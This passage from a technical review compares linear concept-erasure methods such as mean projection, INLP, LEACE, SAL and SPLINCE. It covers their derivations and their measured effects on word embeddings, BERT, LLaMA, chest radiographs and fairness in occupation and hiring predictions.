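Three of INLP's five inventors soon reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) presented R-LACE, which searches for the projection after which the best linear classifier has the highest possible loss. They ran it on the gendered words from the INLP study, without the neutral group. Removing one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50%, and removing more gave no further benefit. They concluded that a single dimension holds all the linearly readable gender in these vectors, which contradicts the "dozens to hundreds" of directions in the 2020 paper.

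The experiment tests the central claim about one direction but does not repeat MP. With two groups, though, both methods have the same goal. MP reaches it without a search, while R-LACE used 50,000 optimisation steps to find a direction that does about as well.

In these experiments, INLP had not reached chance accuracy after removing 20 directions, whereas Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached it after 14. The gap could come from the R-LACE paper's averaging of five runs from random starting points, or from differences in how the researchers trained their classifiers. The number of rounds evidently depends on such choices, but INLP needed many more than one in both studies.

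R-LACE's side effects on GloVe also resemble those of MP. One projection lowered the SimLex correlation from 0.399 to 0.392. The paper uses a different correlation coefficient, which is why the starting value is not 0.373. On WEAT, one R-LACE projection roughly halved the association of mathematics and the arts with gender, from 1.57 to 0.80, while one round of INLP reduced it to 1.10. These are effect sizes, which divide the difference by a standard deviation, so they are not comparable with the scores in the MP study. But in both studies, removing a direction chosen for that purpose reduced the association more than removing the first direction of a classifier.

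A more recent experiment confirms that erasing the mean differences does little harm to word similarity. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applied LEACE, which removes the same differences between group means as MP, to gender in GloVe. LEACE removed two of the 300 dimensions, as expected for three groups, and the WordSim-353 score fell only from 0.70 to 0.69. The same paper tested FaRM, which passes the vectors through a neural network to hide gender from nonlinear classifiers too. FaRM's output kept 295 dimensions, but its score fell to 0.57, so the number of dimensions lost does not reliably indicate the damage when a method does more than project.

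## Other ways to remove the same direction, and their cost to the rest of the space

To hide a binary attribute from linear classifiers, as measured by loss, an affine edit must send the mean difference δ to zero. Many edits meet this condition, and mean projection is the simplest. Others change the embeddings less, or protect information that a task needs. The choice makes little difference if a new classifier is trained on the edited embeddings, but it can matter a great deal if they are fed to an existing model that isn't retrained.

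### Where the embeddings land

MP, LEACE and each step of INLP follow the same pattern. They compute a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates and subtract a matching multiple of a fixed vector. If m is the mean of all the embeddings, the result is

x − [u·(x − m) / (u·d)] d.

Every embedding moves along d, and the weights u determine how far. All embeddings land on the hyperplane through m perpendicular to u. The edit closes the gap between the group means only if d points along δ, but u can be any vector that isn't perpendicular to d.

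- MP uses δ for both u and d.
- A step of INLP uses the classifier's weights for both, so it usually moves the embeddings in a direction that leaves part of δ behind.
- LEACE uses Σ⁻¹δ for u, where Σ is the covariance of all the embeddings, and δ for d.

When u and d are parallel, the projection is orthogonal and moves each embedding to the nearest point on the hyperplane. Otherwise, it is oblique and moves each embedding to the hyperplane at a slant.

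In the earlier example, δ = (2, 2) and the within-group variances are 4 and 1. The gap between the groups adds to the overall spread, so the embeddings of both groups together have variances of 5 and 2 and a covariance of 1. Σ⁻¹δ is then proportional to (1, 4), which is also the direction of the best classifier's weights.

| | Weights u | Movement d | Mean squared change | Length of δ afterwards |
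|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP, centred | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 4.5 | 0 |
| One INLP step | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | 2.65 | 1.46 |
| Two INLP steps | both dimensions | both dimensions | 7 | 0 |
| LEACE | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | 3.6 | 0 |

One INLP step changes the embeddings least, but it doesn't fully remove the attribute, because the two group means are still 1.46 apart. A second step moves every embedding to the overall mean. LEACE puts the embeddings on the same line as the first INLP step does, in the direction (4, −1). INLP moves them there by the shortest route, whereas LEACE moves them along δ, which brings the two group means to the same point.

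"Centred" means that MP subtracts the component of x − m, as in the formula above. The published form subtracts the component of x itself, which also shifts every embedding by the same amount. An existing classifier can't adjust for this shift the way a new one can, so it makes sense to add the constant back.

### Why LEACE makes the smallest change

The LEACE formula for two classes follows from treating each coordinate as a separate problem, as Belrose and colleagues do in a proof in *LEACE*. We assume for now that the overall mean is zero.

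1. A linear edit replaces the coordinate xᵢ with some weighted sum a·x of all the coordinates. The two groups have the same mean afterwards only if a·δ = 0.
2. The change to this coordinate, xᵢ − a·x, is itself a weighted sum, v·x. Its mean square is v·Σv, and the condition on a becomes v·δ = δᵢ, where δᵢ is the i-th coordinate of δ.
3. At the minimum, Σv must be parallel to δ. Otherwise, a small shift of v at right angles to δ would lower the mean square and still satisfy the condition. So v is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ, and the condition gives v = δᵢ Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ).
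4. Each coordinate therefore loses δᵢ times a number that is the same for all coordinates, and the whole embedding loses that number times δ.

With the mean put back, the formula is

x − [Σ⁻¹δ·(x − m) / (Σ⁻¹δ·δ)] δ.

Because the problem splits up in this way, weighting some coordinates more heavily when measuring the change does not alter the answer. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE minimises the average squared change for every measure of distance based on an inner product.

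Their general formula works for any number of classes. It whitens the data, which means rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction, then orthogonally projects out the differences between the class means, and finally undoes the rescaling. With two classes, δ is the only difference to project out, and the formula reduces to the one above.

An example from *LEACE* shows how a slanted projection can preserve information. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus the label, which is also 1 or −1. The four possible embeddings are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). Only the second coordinate has a different mean for each label. MP sets it to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which is unrelated to the label but estimates the second well. This reduces the mean squared change to 1.

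Oracle LEACE, which EleutherAI derives in a blog post, makes an even smaller edit. It requires the label of every embedding at the time of the edit, so it can't be used on a CV whose author's gender is unknown. With two groups of equal size, it moves each group half of δ towards the other. In the covariance example, the mean squared change is 2, compared with 3.6 for ordinary LEACE. But because the movement depends on the label, the edited embeddings can still reveal it. For example, if all coordinates were whole numbers and each group moved by a quarter towards the other, the fractions would reveal the group. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the attribute better than networks trained on the original data, so EleutherAI advises against training deep networks on these embeddings.

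### When plain removal is already optimal

MP and LEACE make the same edit, apart from the constant shift, whenever Σδ is a multiple of δ. In the covariance example, this would happen if both within-group variances were 4. Embeddings typically vary much more in some directions than in others, so the two edits are unlikely to match exactly.

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove a special case of this for activation steering, which changes a generative model's internal vectors while it produces text or images. A common way to suppress a concept is to compute s, the difference between the average vectors with and without the concept, and replace each vector h with h − (h·s)s. They show that this gives the same result as LEACE if the vectors have mean zero, a variance of 1 on every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. As with MP, s must also be scaled to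 length 1, a step the paper describes as optional.

They are mainly interested in replacing one concept with another. Subtracting twice the component turns the mean difference δ into −δ, and doubling the subtraction in the LEACE formula does this with the smallest average change. MidSteer extends the idea to pairs of concepts that don't divide the whole dataset between them. Because all these edits are affine, developers can often build them into a layer's weights, so they add no computation during generation.

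### Spectral and adversarial removal

Spectral attribute removal (SAL; Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) computes the covariance between each embedding coordinate and each label. It then finds the directions in which these covariances are strongest, called singular vectors, and projects them out orthogonally. With two classes, the only such direction is δ, so SAL and MP are the same method. With more classes, the covariance with each label is a multiple of the difference between that class's mean and the overall mean. SAL therefore removes the same space as MP's k − 1 differences if it removes every direction with nonzero covariance. If it removes fewer, some difference between the class means remains.

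R-LACE trains a classifier to predict the attribute while adjusting an orthogonal projection to raise that classifier's loss. With two classes and one direction to remove, only the projection that removes δ raises the loss to that of a constant guess.

Belrose and colleagues compared INLP, R-LACE and LEACE for removing gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. They let INLP and R-LACE remove between 1 and 100 directions, while LEACE removed one. Only LEACE brought a logistic regression down to chance accuracy while changing the embeddings only slightly. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster. The comparison did not include MP, which would remove the same mean difference but would change the embeddings somewhat more.

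### Keeping what the task needs

The edit with the smallest average change can do more harm than a larger one. If most surgeons in a dataset are men, the mean difference for gender overlaps with the mean difference for occupation, so removing the gender difference with MP or LEACE usually changes the occupation difference too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which reduces δ to zero but leaves the covariance between the embeddings and a chosen task label unchanged. Among all edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE makes the smallest average change.

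For two groups and a yes-or-no task, SPLINCE also fits the pattern above. Let τ be the difference between the average embeddings of the two task classes. SPLINCE moves the embeddings along δ, like MP and LEACE, but uses weights u with u·τ = 0, so τ doesn't change. In the covariance example with τ = (2, 0), u must be (0, 1). The mean squared change is then 4, which is between the values for LEACE and MP.

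The change grows quickly as τ gets closer to δ. With τ = (2, 1), it is 18, while the total variance of the original embeddings is 7. If τ is parallel to δ, no such edit exists, because it would have to remove and preserve the same direction. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that putting the task first can distort the embeddings, and found that SPLINCE sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network.

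A theorem in the SPLINCE paper implies that SPLINCE keeps no more information about the task than MP does for linear classifiers. If two projections send exactly the same vectors to zero, they also move the same pairs of embeddings to a single point. An invertible linear map therefore turns the output of one projection into the output of the other, and any weights for one output can be converted into weights for the other that give the same scores. A linear model trained on either output makes the same predictions, provided that its loss has a unique minimum and training includes no penalty on large weights.

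The covariance example makes this easy to see. Write a and b for the two coordinates of an embedding, measured from the overall mean:

- MP moves the embedding to (a − b) times (0.5, −0.5).
- LEACE moves it to (a − b) times (0.8, −0.2).
- SPLINCE, with τ = (2, 0), moves it to (a − b) times (1, 0).

All three methods keep only the number a − b, and they differ only in the direction and scale they give it. A new classifier can make up for a smaller scale with larger weights. If training penalises large weights, the classifier can only partly make up for it, so the method with the larger scale has an advantage. Without retraining, both direction and scale matter.

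Holstege and colleagues tested this on biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed gender from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model predicted the right occupation. Because gender has two classes here, the SAL results also apply to MP.

| | Accuracy, final layer frozen | Accuracy, final layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.31% | 81.55% |
| SAL | 78.35% | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 81.62% |
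| SPLINCE | 81.11% | 81.64% |

With the final layer frozen, SAL lowers performance by about three percentage points, and the oblique projections barely lower it. After refitting, the differences are well within the margin of error, even though the refitting included a penalty.

The penalty mattered more when gender and the task were closely linked. The task in a second experiment was to recognise professors, and the researchers varied how often "professor" coincided with "male" in the training data. At 90%, the squared length of the covariance between embeddings and task label fell to 7% of its original value with LEACE and to 0.1% with SAL. SPLINCE preserves this covariance by design, and it was more accurate on test data where occupation and gender were unrelated. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers weakened the penalty, as the theorem predicts.

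They also applied the methods to Llama language models without retraining them. The models had to continue phrases such as "the plumber wanted that", and the aim was to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender, as in *waitress*. In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score multiplied the odds of *he* over *she* by 3.59, and a one-unit rise in its factual score multiplied them by 15.71. All three methods reduced the stereotype multiplier to between 0.79 and 0.85. The factual multiplier fell to 5.90 with SAL and 12.14 with LEACE, but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE protected the factual information best, but it also made the model rely on that information more than before, which shows that preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same.

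### Amnesic probing with MP, LEACE and INLP

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which also uses frozen models. They removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's embeddings and checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. Any edit may do some harm, so the technique needs two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, which should do less damage. The other supplies the correct labels alongside the edited embeddings, which should restore performance if the edit removed only the label information.

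Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on BERT with INLP, MP and LEACE. They removed dependency relations (such as subject and object, 41 classes), fine parts of speech (45 classes) and coarse parts of speech (12 classes). MP and LEACE removed one direction per class, while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, respectively. In the main version of the test, BERT starts at 94% accuracy because it can see the word it has to predict.

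| Word-prediction accuracy | Dependency relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| MP | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random, as many as MP | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

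Removing a property with MP or LEACE lowered accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points, while removing a few dozen random directions lowered it by less than half a point, so BERT evidently uses something that MP and LEACE remove. With INLP, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether BERT uses them.

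However, this control was unfair to INLP. BERT's embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing. The 4.67% is probably the score for guessing the same word every time. In a version of the test where BERT can't see the word, removing 900 random directions gave exactly the same accuracy. INLP's 779 directions overlapped, so removing them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test data by only 629, from 739 to 110. A fair control would have removed 629 random directions. In the original study by Elazar and colleagues, INLP did more damage than removing random directions for all three properties. The stronger objection to INLP is that a model with 110 dimensions left has lost so much that its failures are hard to attribute to anything in particular.

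All three methods hid the properties reasonably well. A new linear classifier's accuracy on dependency relations fell from about 75% to 14.33% after MP or LEACE and to 9.73% after INLP, compared with 11.44% for always guessing the largest class. The average cosine similarity between the original and edited embeddings was 0.80 to 0.91 after MP and 0.89 to 0.95 after LEACE. After INLP it was 0.80 for coarse parts of speech but only 0.31 and 0.37 for the other two properties.

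With MP, adding the correct labels raised accuracy to about 96.8% for all three properties, and LEACE's results were within 0.2 points of MP's. With INLP, accuracy reached 87.06%, 92.23% and 96.56%. INLP had therefore destroyed other useful information for the first two properties, where it removed hundreds of directions, but very little for the third, where it removed 240. The close match between MP and LEACE fits the theorem about refitted models, because a layer must be trained to use the added labels.

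Removing coarse parts of speech also lowered accuracy much more on determiners such as *the* than on nouns, as one would expect. Accuracy on determiners dropped by 68 percentage points with MP and 79 with INLP, while accuracy on nouns dropped by 5 and 16 points. These figures probably come from few words, since the determiner results are consistent with a sample of only 34. All the results come from single runs, although the researchers saw similar results when they repeated some of them.

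Word prediction was worse after MP than after LEACE for every property, by 3 to 7 points in the table and by 2 to 4 when the word was hidden from BERT, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues consider the two methods highly comparable. Both methods remove the differences between the same class means, so this gap is weak evidence of how much BERT relies on the property. It more likely reflects where MP puts the embeddings, including the shift of their overall mean, which BERT's frozen output layer can't correct. The smaller drop with LEACE is therefore the better estimate of how much a frozen model depends on a property.

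The choice of method can also change the conclusion about where a model uses a property. Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, removing information about 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had little effect until layer 8, and accuracy fell most at layer 11. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and had the greatest effect at layer 6, but parts of speech could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

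### Editing every layer of a language model

Small distortions add up when an edit applies to a whole network. In the same paper, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models from 2023, a procedure they called concept scrubbing. Because an edit to one layer changes the inputs of all later ones, they worked through the layers in order, computing each edit from inputs that already reflected the earlier edits.

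The table gives performance in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the score from predicting words by their frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
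| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL, which here removes the same space as MP, made every model worse than simple word frequencies. LEACE did much less damage to the LLaMA models, though three of the four Pythia models were still worse than word frequencies. Since both methods remove the same linear information, a researcher with only the SAL results would have greatly overestimated how much these models depend on parts of speech. Part of the difference may again come from the overall mean, which LEACE restores and the version of SAL in this experiment did not.

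An oblique projection can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the covariance example, LEACE moves an embedding from (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4), measured relative to the overall mean, which puts it about 17% farther from the mean. In early experiments with LEACE, the vectors in some layers grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending LEACE with SAL whenever the edit increased the total variance of a layer's vectors. Any such blend still reduces the mean differences to zero. In exact arithmetic, LEACE can't increase the total variance of the data used to compute it, so the failures probably came from rounding errors or inaccurate estimates of Σ.

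Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, question whether average distance is the right measure of damage. They argue that the embeddings of real inputs occupy only a small, structured part of the space, and that an edit does more harm to other concepts if it moves an embedding out of that part. Their method uses an embedding's nearest neighbours to estimate which directions are typical there, and moves the embedding only in those directions. It targets nonlinear traces of a concept, but two of its three versions start with LEACE to make the class means equal.

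## Gender in biographies and the fairness of occupation predictions

Developers usually hide gender from a classifier so that it will treat men and women alike, but a gender classifier's failure on the edited embeddings is only indirect evidence of equal treatment. In a more direct test, a classifier predicts people's occupations from short web biographies, and researchers check whether it recognises female surgeons as often as male ones. Removing mean differences narrows the gap between men and women on this test by an amount that depends on which difference researchers remove and whether they retrain the occupation classifier afterwards.

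### Measuring the gap

Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues collected the biographies in 2019. Some later disappeared from the web, leaving the INLP and MP studies with 393,423 biographies of people in 28 occupations. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used 65% of these biographies for training, 10% for development and 25% for testing.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people of a given gender and occupation whom the classifier assigns to the right occupation:

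TPR(g, y) = P(prediction = y | gender = g, occupation = y).

The TPR gap for an occupation is the difference between women and men:

Gap(y) = TPR(female, y) − TPR(male, y).

Suppose that 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a classifier recognises 70% of the women and 80% of the men. The gap, women's rate minus men's, is −0.10. The classifier finds 14 women and 64 men, so a recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would see a group that is 18% women, an even smaller share than the actual 20%.

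To get one number for all 28 occupations, researchers take the root mean square of the gaps:

RMS gap = √[(1/28) Σ Gap(y)²].

Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out, but also hides which gender the classifier favours. The studies therefore also report the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women. A high correlation means that the classifier recognises women best where they are already common, so it exaggerates existing imbalances.

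### Twenty-eight mean differences against hundreds of rounds

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested three ways of turning a biography into a vector. A bag of words records which words occur in the text, FastText gives an average of word embeddings, and BERT produces one vector for the whole text. They then used logistic regression to predict the occupation from the vector.

| | Accuracy | RMS gap | Correlation with share of women |
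|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, original | 77.6% | 0.182 | 0.895 |
| Bag of words, INLP | 77.1% | 0.111 | 0.65 |
| Bag of words, MP | 76.7% | 0.001 | 0.58 |
| FastText, original | 77.9% | 0.172 | 0.891 |
| FastText, INLP | 73.6% | 0.103 | 0.493 |
| FastText, MP | 75.6% | 0.092 | 0.522 |
| BERT, original | 74.7% | 0.153 | 0.852 |
| BERT, INLP | 74.7% | 0.065 | 0.353 |
| BERT, MP | 75.2% | 0.087 | 0.395 |

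MP reduced the gap by 47% with FastText and 43% with BERT, while INLP reduced it by 40% and 58%. Neither method is clearly better, and both leave a substantial gap. The study's main text reports higher percentages because it measures every reduction against the bag-of-words gap of 0.182. Its summary table also gives 0.083 instead of 0.087 for MP with BERT.

The gap of 0.001 is almost certainly an error. The test set has about 98,000 biographies, or roughly 3,500 per occupation. Even a classifier equally likely to recognise men and women would show an RMS gap of about 0.014 from random variation in samples of that size. Random gaps would also be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.58 with the share of women. The accuracy for unedited BERT looks doubtful too, because a projection can only discard information, and yet this accuracy is the same as the INLP figure and lower than the MP figure.

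In this experiment, MP used 28 directions, one for each occupation, rather than a single one. Each direction was the difference between the average female biography and the average male biography in that occupation. INLP could remove far more directions, since it ran for 100 rounds on the bag of words, 150 on FastText and 300 on BERT.

If one takes a difference vector for each of the 28 occupations and makes these vectors perpendicular, removing them gives female and male nurses the same mean, and likewise for every other occupation. The overall means for women and men still differ, because they work in these occupations in different proportions.

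### One overall edit, before and after refitting

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues tried the other option on the same kind of data. They removed a single direction from BERT's last-layer embeddings, which eliminated the overall mean difference between women's and men's biographies.

| | Accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same occupation classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
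| After LEACE, refitted occupation classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The edit more than halved the gap and lowered the correlation with the share of women from 0.867 to 0.392, but it also reduced accuracy by two percentage points. When the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but about two thirds of the improvement in fairness disappeared.

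A single overall mean projection would probably give about the same result after refitting, because it sends the same direction to zero as LEACE. If developers retrain the final layer, 0.158 is therefore a better estimate than 0.084 of what removing one direction can achieve.

The refitted classifier could not use a difference in overall means, but it still had a gap in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men in the same occupation. Equal overall means guarantee statistical parity, which is equal average scores for women and men as a whole, but they don't guarantee equal TPRs within an occupation. A classifier that is always right has no TPR gap, but it violates parity because it predicts "nurse" for more women than men.

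### How an overall projection can create a gap

He and colleagues proved that these two aims conflict whenever the attribute is associated with the task. Their starting point is a decomposition of the covariance between embeddings and attribute. Suppose the task is to distinguish nurses from surgeons, and let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men. Then

Cov(x, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀),

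where

- q is the share of nurses,
- c₁ and c₀ are the covariances with gender among nurses and among surgeons,
- ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of women in the two occupations,
- μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean embeddings of the two occupations.

The terms with c₀ and c₁ describe how women differ from men in the same occupation. The last term exists only because the occupations have different shares of women.

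Overall linear guarding by loss requires the left side to be zero. If the occupations still have different means and different shares of women, the last term is not zero, so c₀ or c₁ must be nonzero to cancel it, which means that women and men have different means in at least one occupation. An embedding that keeps its linear information about occupation can be guarded overall or within each occupation, but not both.

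For example, a dataset might contain 50 nurses, 40 of them women, and 50 surgeons, 10 of them women. The first coordinate a is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and the second, b, is 1 for women and 0 for men. Within each occupation, the covariance with gender is (0, 0.16). The last term is 0.25 × 0.6 × (1, 0.6) = (0.15, 0.09), so the total covariance is (0.15, 0.25).

The overall mean difference δ is (0.6, 1). Projecting it out leaves only one number per person, a − 0.6b. This number is 1 for male nurses, 0.4 for female nurses, 0 for male surgeons and −0.6 for female surgeons. The average is now 0.2 for both women and men, but in each occupation men score 0.6 higher than women. A classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 would label every female nurse a surgeon.

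A retrained classifier could move its cut-off to 0.2 and get everyone right, but only because this example has no noise. Suppose instead that both coordinates also vary from person to person, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear classifier then gives these results:

| Direction removed | Accuracy | Female nurses recognised | Male nurses recognised | Gap for nurses |
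|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.0% | 72.4% | +0.18 |
| Overall difference, (0.6, 1) | 69.0% | 63.4% | 91.5% | −0.28 |
| Difference within occupations, (0, 1) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |

The overall projection reverses the gap and widens it. Accuracy also falls sharply, because the projection brings female nurses close to male surgeons, and these two groups make up 80% of the people. Removing the difference within occupations leaves only the first coordinate, so predictions treat women and men alike and accuracy falls only slightly.

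He and colleagues derive a general formula for this effect. Let β be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are nurses, which is 0.6 in the example. If an occupation score separates nurses from surgeons equally well among women and among men, overall guarding multiplies the distance between female nurses and male surgeons by 1 − β and the distance between male nurses and female surgeons by 1 + β. In the example, both distances start at 1 and become 0.4 and 1.6, respectively.

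More elaborate edits do not avoid the conflict. SPLINCE keeps the covariance with the task label, so by the decomposition it must leave a difference within some task label. Even an edit that hid the attribute from every nonlinear classifier would have the same problem. He et al. prove that if the embeddings contain no information about the attribute overall, any score that carries information about a task associated with the attribute must also carry information about the attribute among people with the same task label.

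Conditional leakage is information about gender that remains among people with the same occupation. It can survive even when gender and occupation are unrelated. If women have higher values than men among nurses and lower values by the same amount among surgeons, the two differences cancel out in the overall difference between women and men. LEACE removes the difference within an occupation only if it is parallel to the overall difference.

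This may explain the BERT results, though He and colleagues did not study the biographies. With 28 occupations and 768 dimensions, women's and men's biographies probably differ in somewhat different ways in each occupation, and one direction can't capture all of these differences. A retrained classifier can use the differences that remain. The MP study instead removed 28 directions, one for the gender difference within each occupation. If the researchers trained their classifier on projected biographies, as in the INLP study, MP reduced the gap with BERT by 43% even after retraining, compared with 20% for the single LEACE edit. The comparison is rough because the unedited gaps were different and MP removed 27 more directions.

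### Erasing the attribute within each task label

He and colleagues' remedy, task-conditional LEACE, computes the mean difference between the attribute's two groups separately for each task label, which gives at most two directions for a yes-or-no task. It applies LEACE to these directions instead of the overall difference, so the edit still makes the smallest average change that meets its condition. Fitting the edit requires data labeled with both the attribute and the task, but the edit can then be applied to new embeddings without either label.

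The per-occupation mean projection (MP) from 2022 applies the same idea to 28 occupation labels, using an orthogonal projection. He et al. add an analysis of why the target matters, and they change the embeddings less.

After the projection, the covariance between embeddings and attribute is (ρ₁ − ρ₀) times the covariance between embeddings and task label, so a linear classifier can still predict the attribute through the task. In the noiseless example, guessing that every nurse is a woman and every surgeon a man is right 80% of the time. The method is therefore unsuitable for stopping a recipient from learning gender at all. It is more suitable when the recipient is supposed to learn the occupation anyway, because most of the remaining information about gender then follows from the occupation.

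### Chest tubes and faces

The medical test concerned privacy, but it has the same structure as the biography test. He and colleagues used 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has been treated. The two are strongly associated. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one, so β is 0.77.

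The researchers measured detection and leakage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a classifier given only the diagnosis gets 0.5 + β/2 = 0.886 for the tube. The table shows results for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. The "best attacker" is either a logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

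| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE passed the usual checks. A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit the edit scored exactly 0.5, and the best attacker's overall score was 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker could still predict who had a tube with an AUROC of 0.771. Task-conditional LEACE would also seem to leak more than LEACE from the overall scores alone, although the two hardly differ within a diagnosis.

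As the theory predicts, overall erasure reduced performance most for treated patients, the counterpart of the female nurses in the example. LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for separating treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition from about 0.95 to about 0.61. For untreated pneumothoraces, the AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. Task-conditional LEACE avoided three quarters of the linear classifier's total performance loss, and two other image models gave similar results.

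The guarantee of task-conditional LEACE depends on enough data for every combination of labels. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, which probably explains why the linear attacker did slightly better after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE. When the researchers fitted the edits on the same embeddings they planned to release, the linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE. Some of the leakage after LEACE is therefore due to what LEACE targets, in addition to any caused by small samples.

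One existing defence made the tube easier to predict within a diagnosis, raising a neural network's AUROC from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944. Much like Oracle LEACE, it subtracts the overall mean difference from each embedding according to the patient's own attribute. This also removes the part of the difference that comes from the diagnosis, which pushes patients with the same diagnosis apart.

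He and colleagues also used four image models to test 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs. Most of these pairs, such as narrow eyes and big lips, are only weakly associated. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still reached an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, mostly through nonlinear patterns. For linear classifiers, task-conditional LEACE reduced the losses described by the formula from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007.

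Almost all of that benefit came from the third of pairs with the strongest association, and over all 85 pairs it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third with the weakest association, the method was very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes two directions instead of one. Developers can estimate in advance whether the choice matters, since predictions from the unedited embeddings and the formula missed the actual loss by only about 0.003 on average.

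### Hiring decisions by language models

Language models can also make decisions about people directly, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs from information technology and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added details such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

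They then edited the activations, or internal vectors, of four open models. For each layer they computed two differences between group means, one between White and Black people and one between men and women. They divided each coordinate of a difference by that coordinate's standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. At every word and every layer, they replaced the activation v with

v − (v·u − b)u

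for each of the two directions u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average components along u. This moves all activations to the midpoint instead of to zero. In earlier trials, setting the component to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to below one. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

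The method starts from mean differences but differs slightly from MP. It divides by the standard deviations, which turns the direction away from δ, so projecting along it leaves part of the mean difference. In the earlier covariance example, with overall variances of 5 and 2, about 22% of the length of δ would remain. The experiment therefore shows that an edit along such a direction can change decisions, but it does not show that the activations were linearly guarded.

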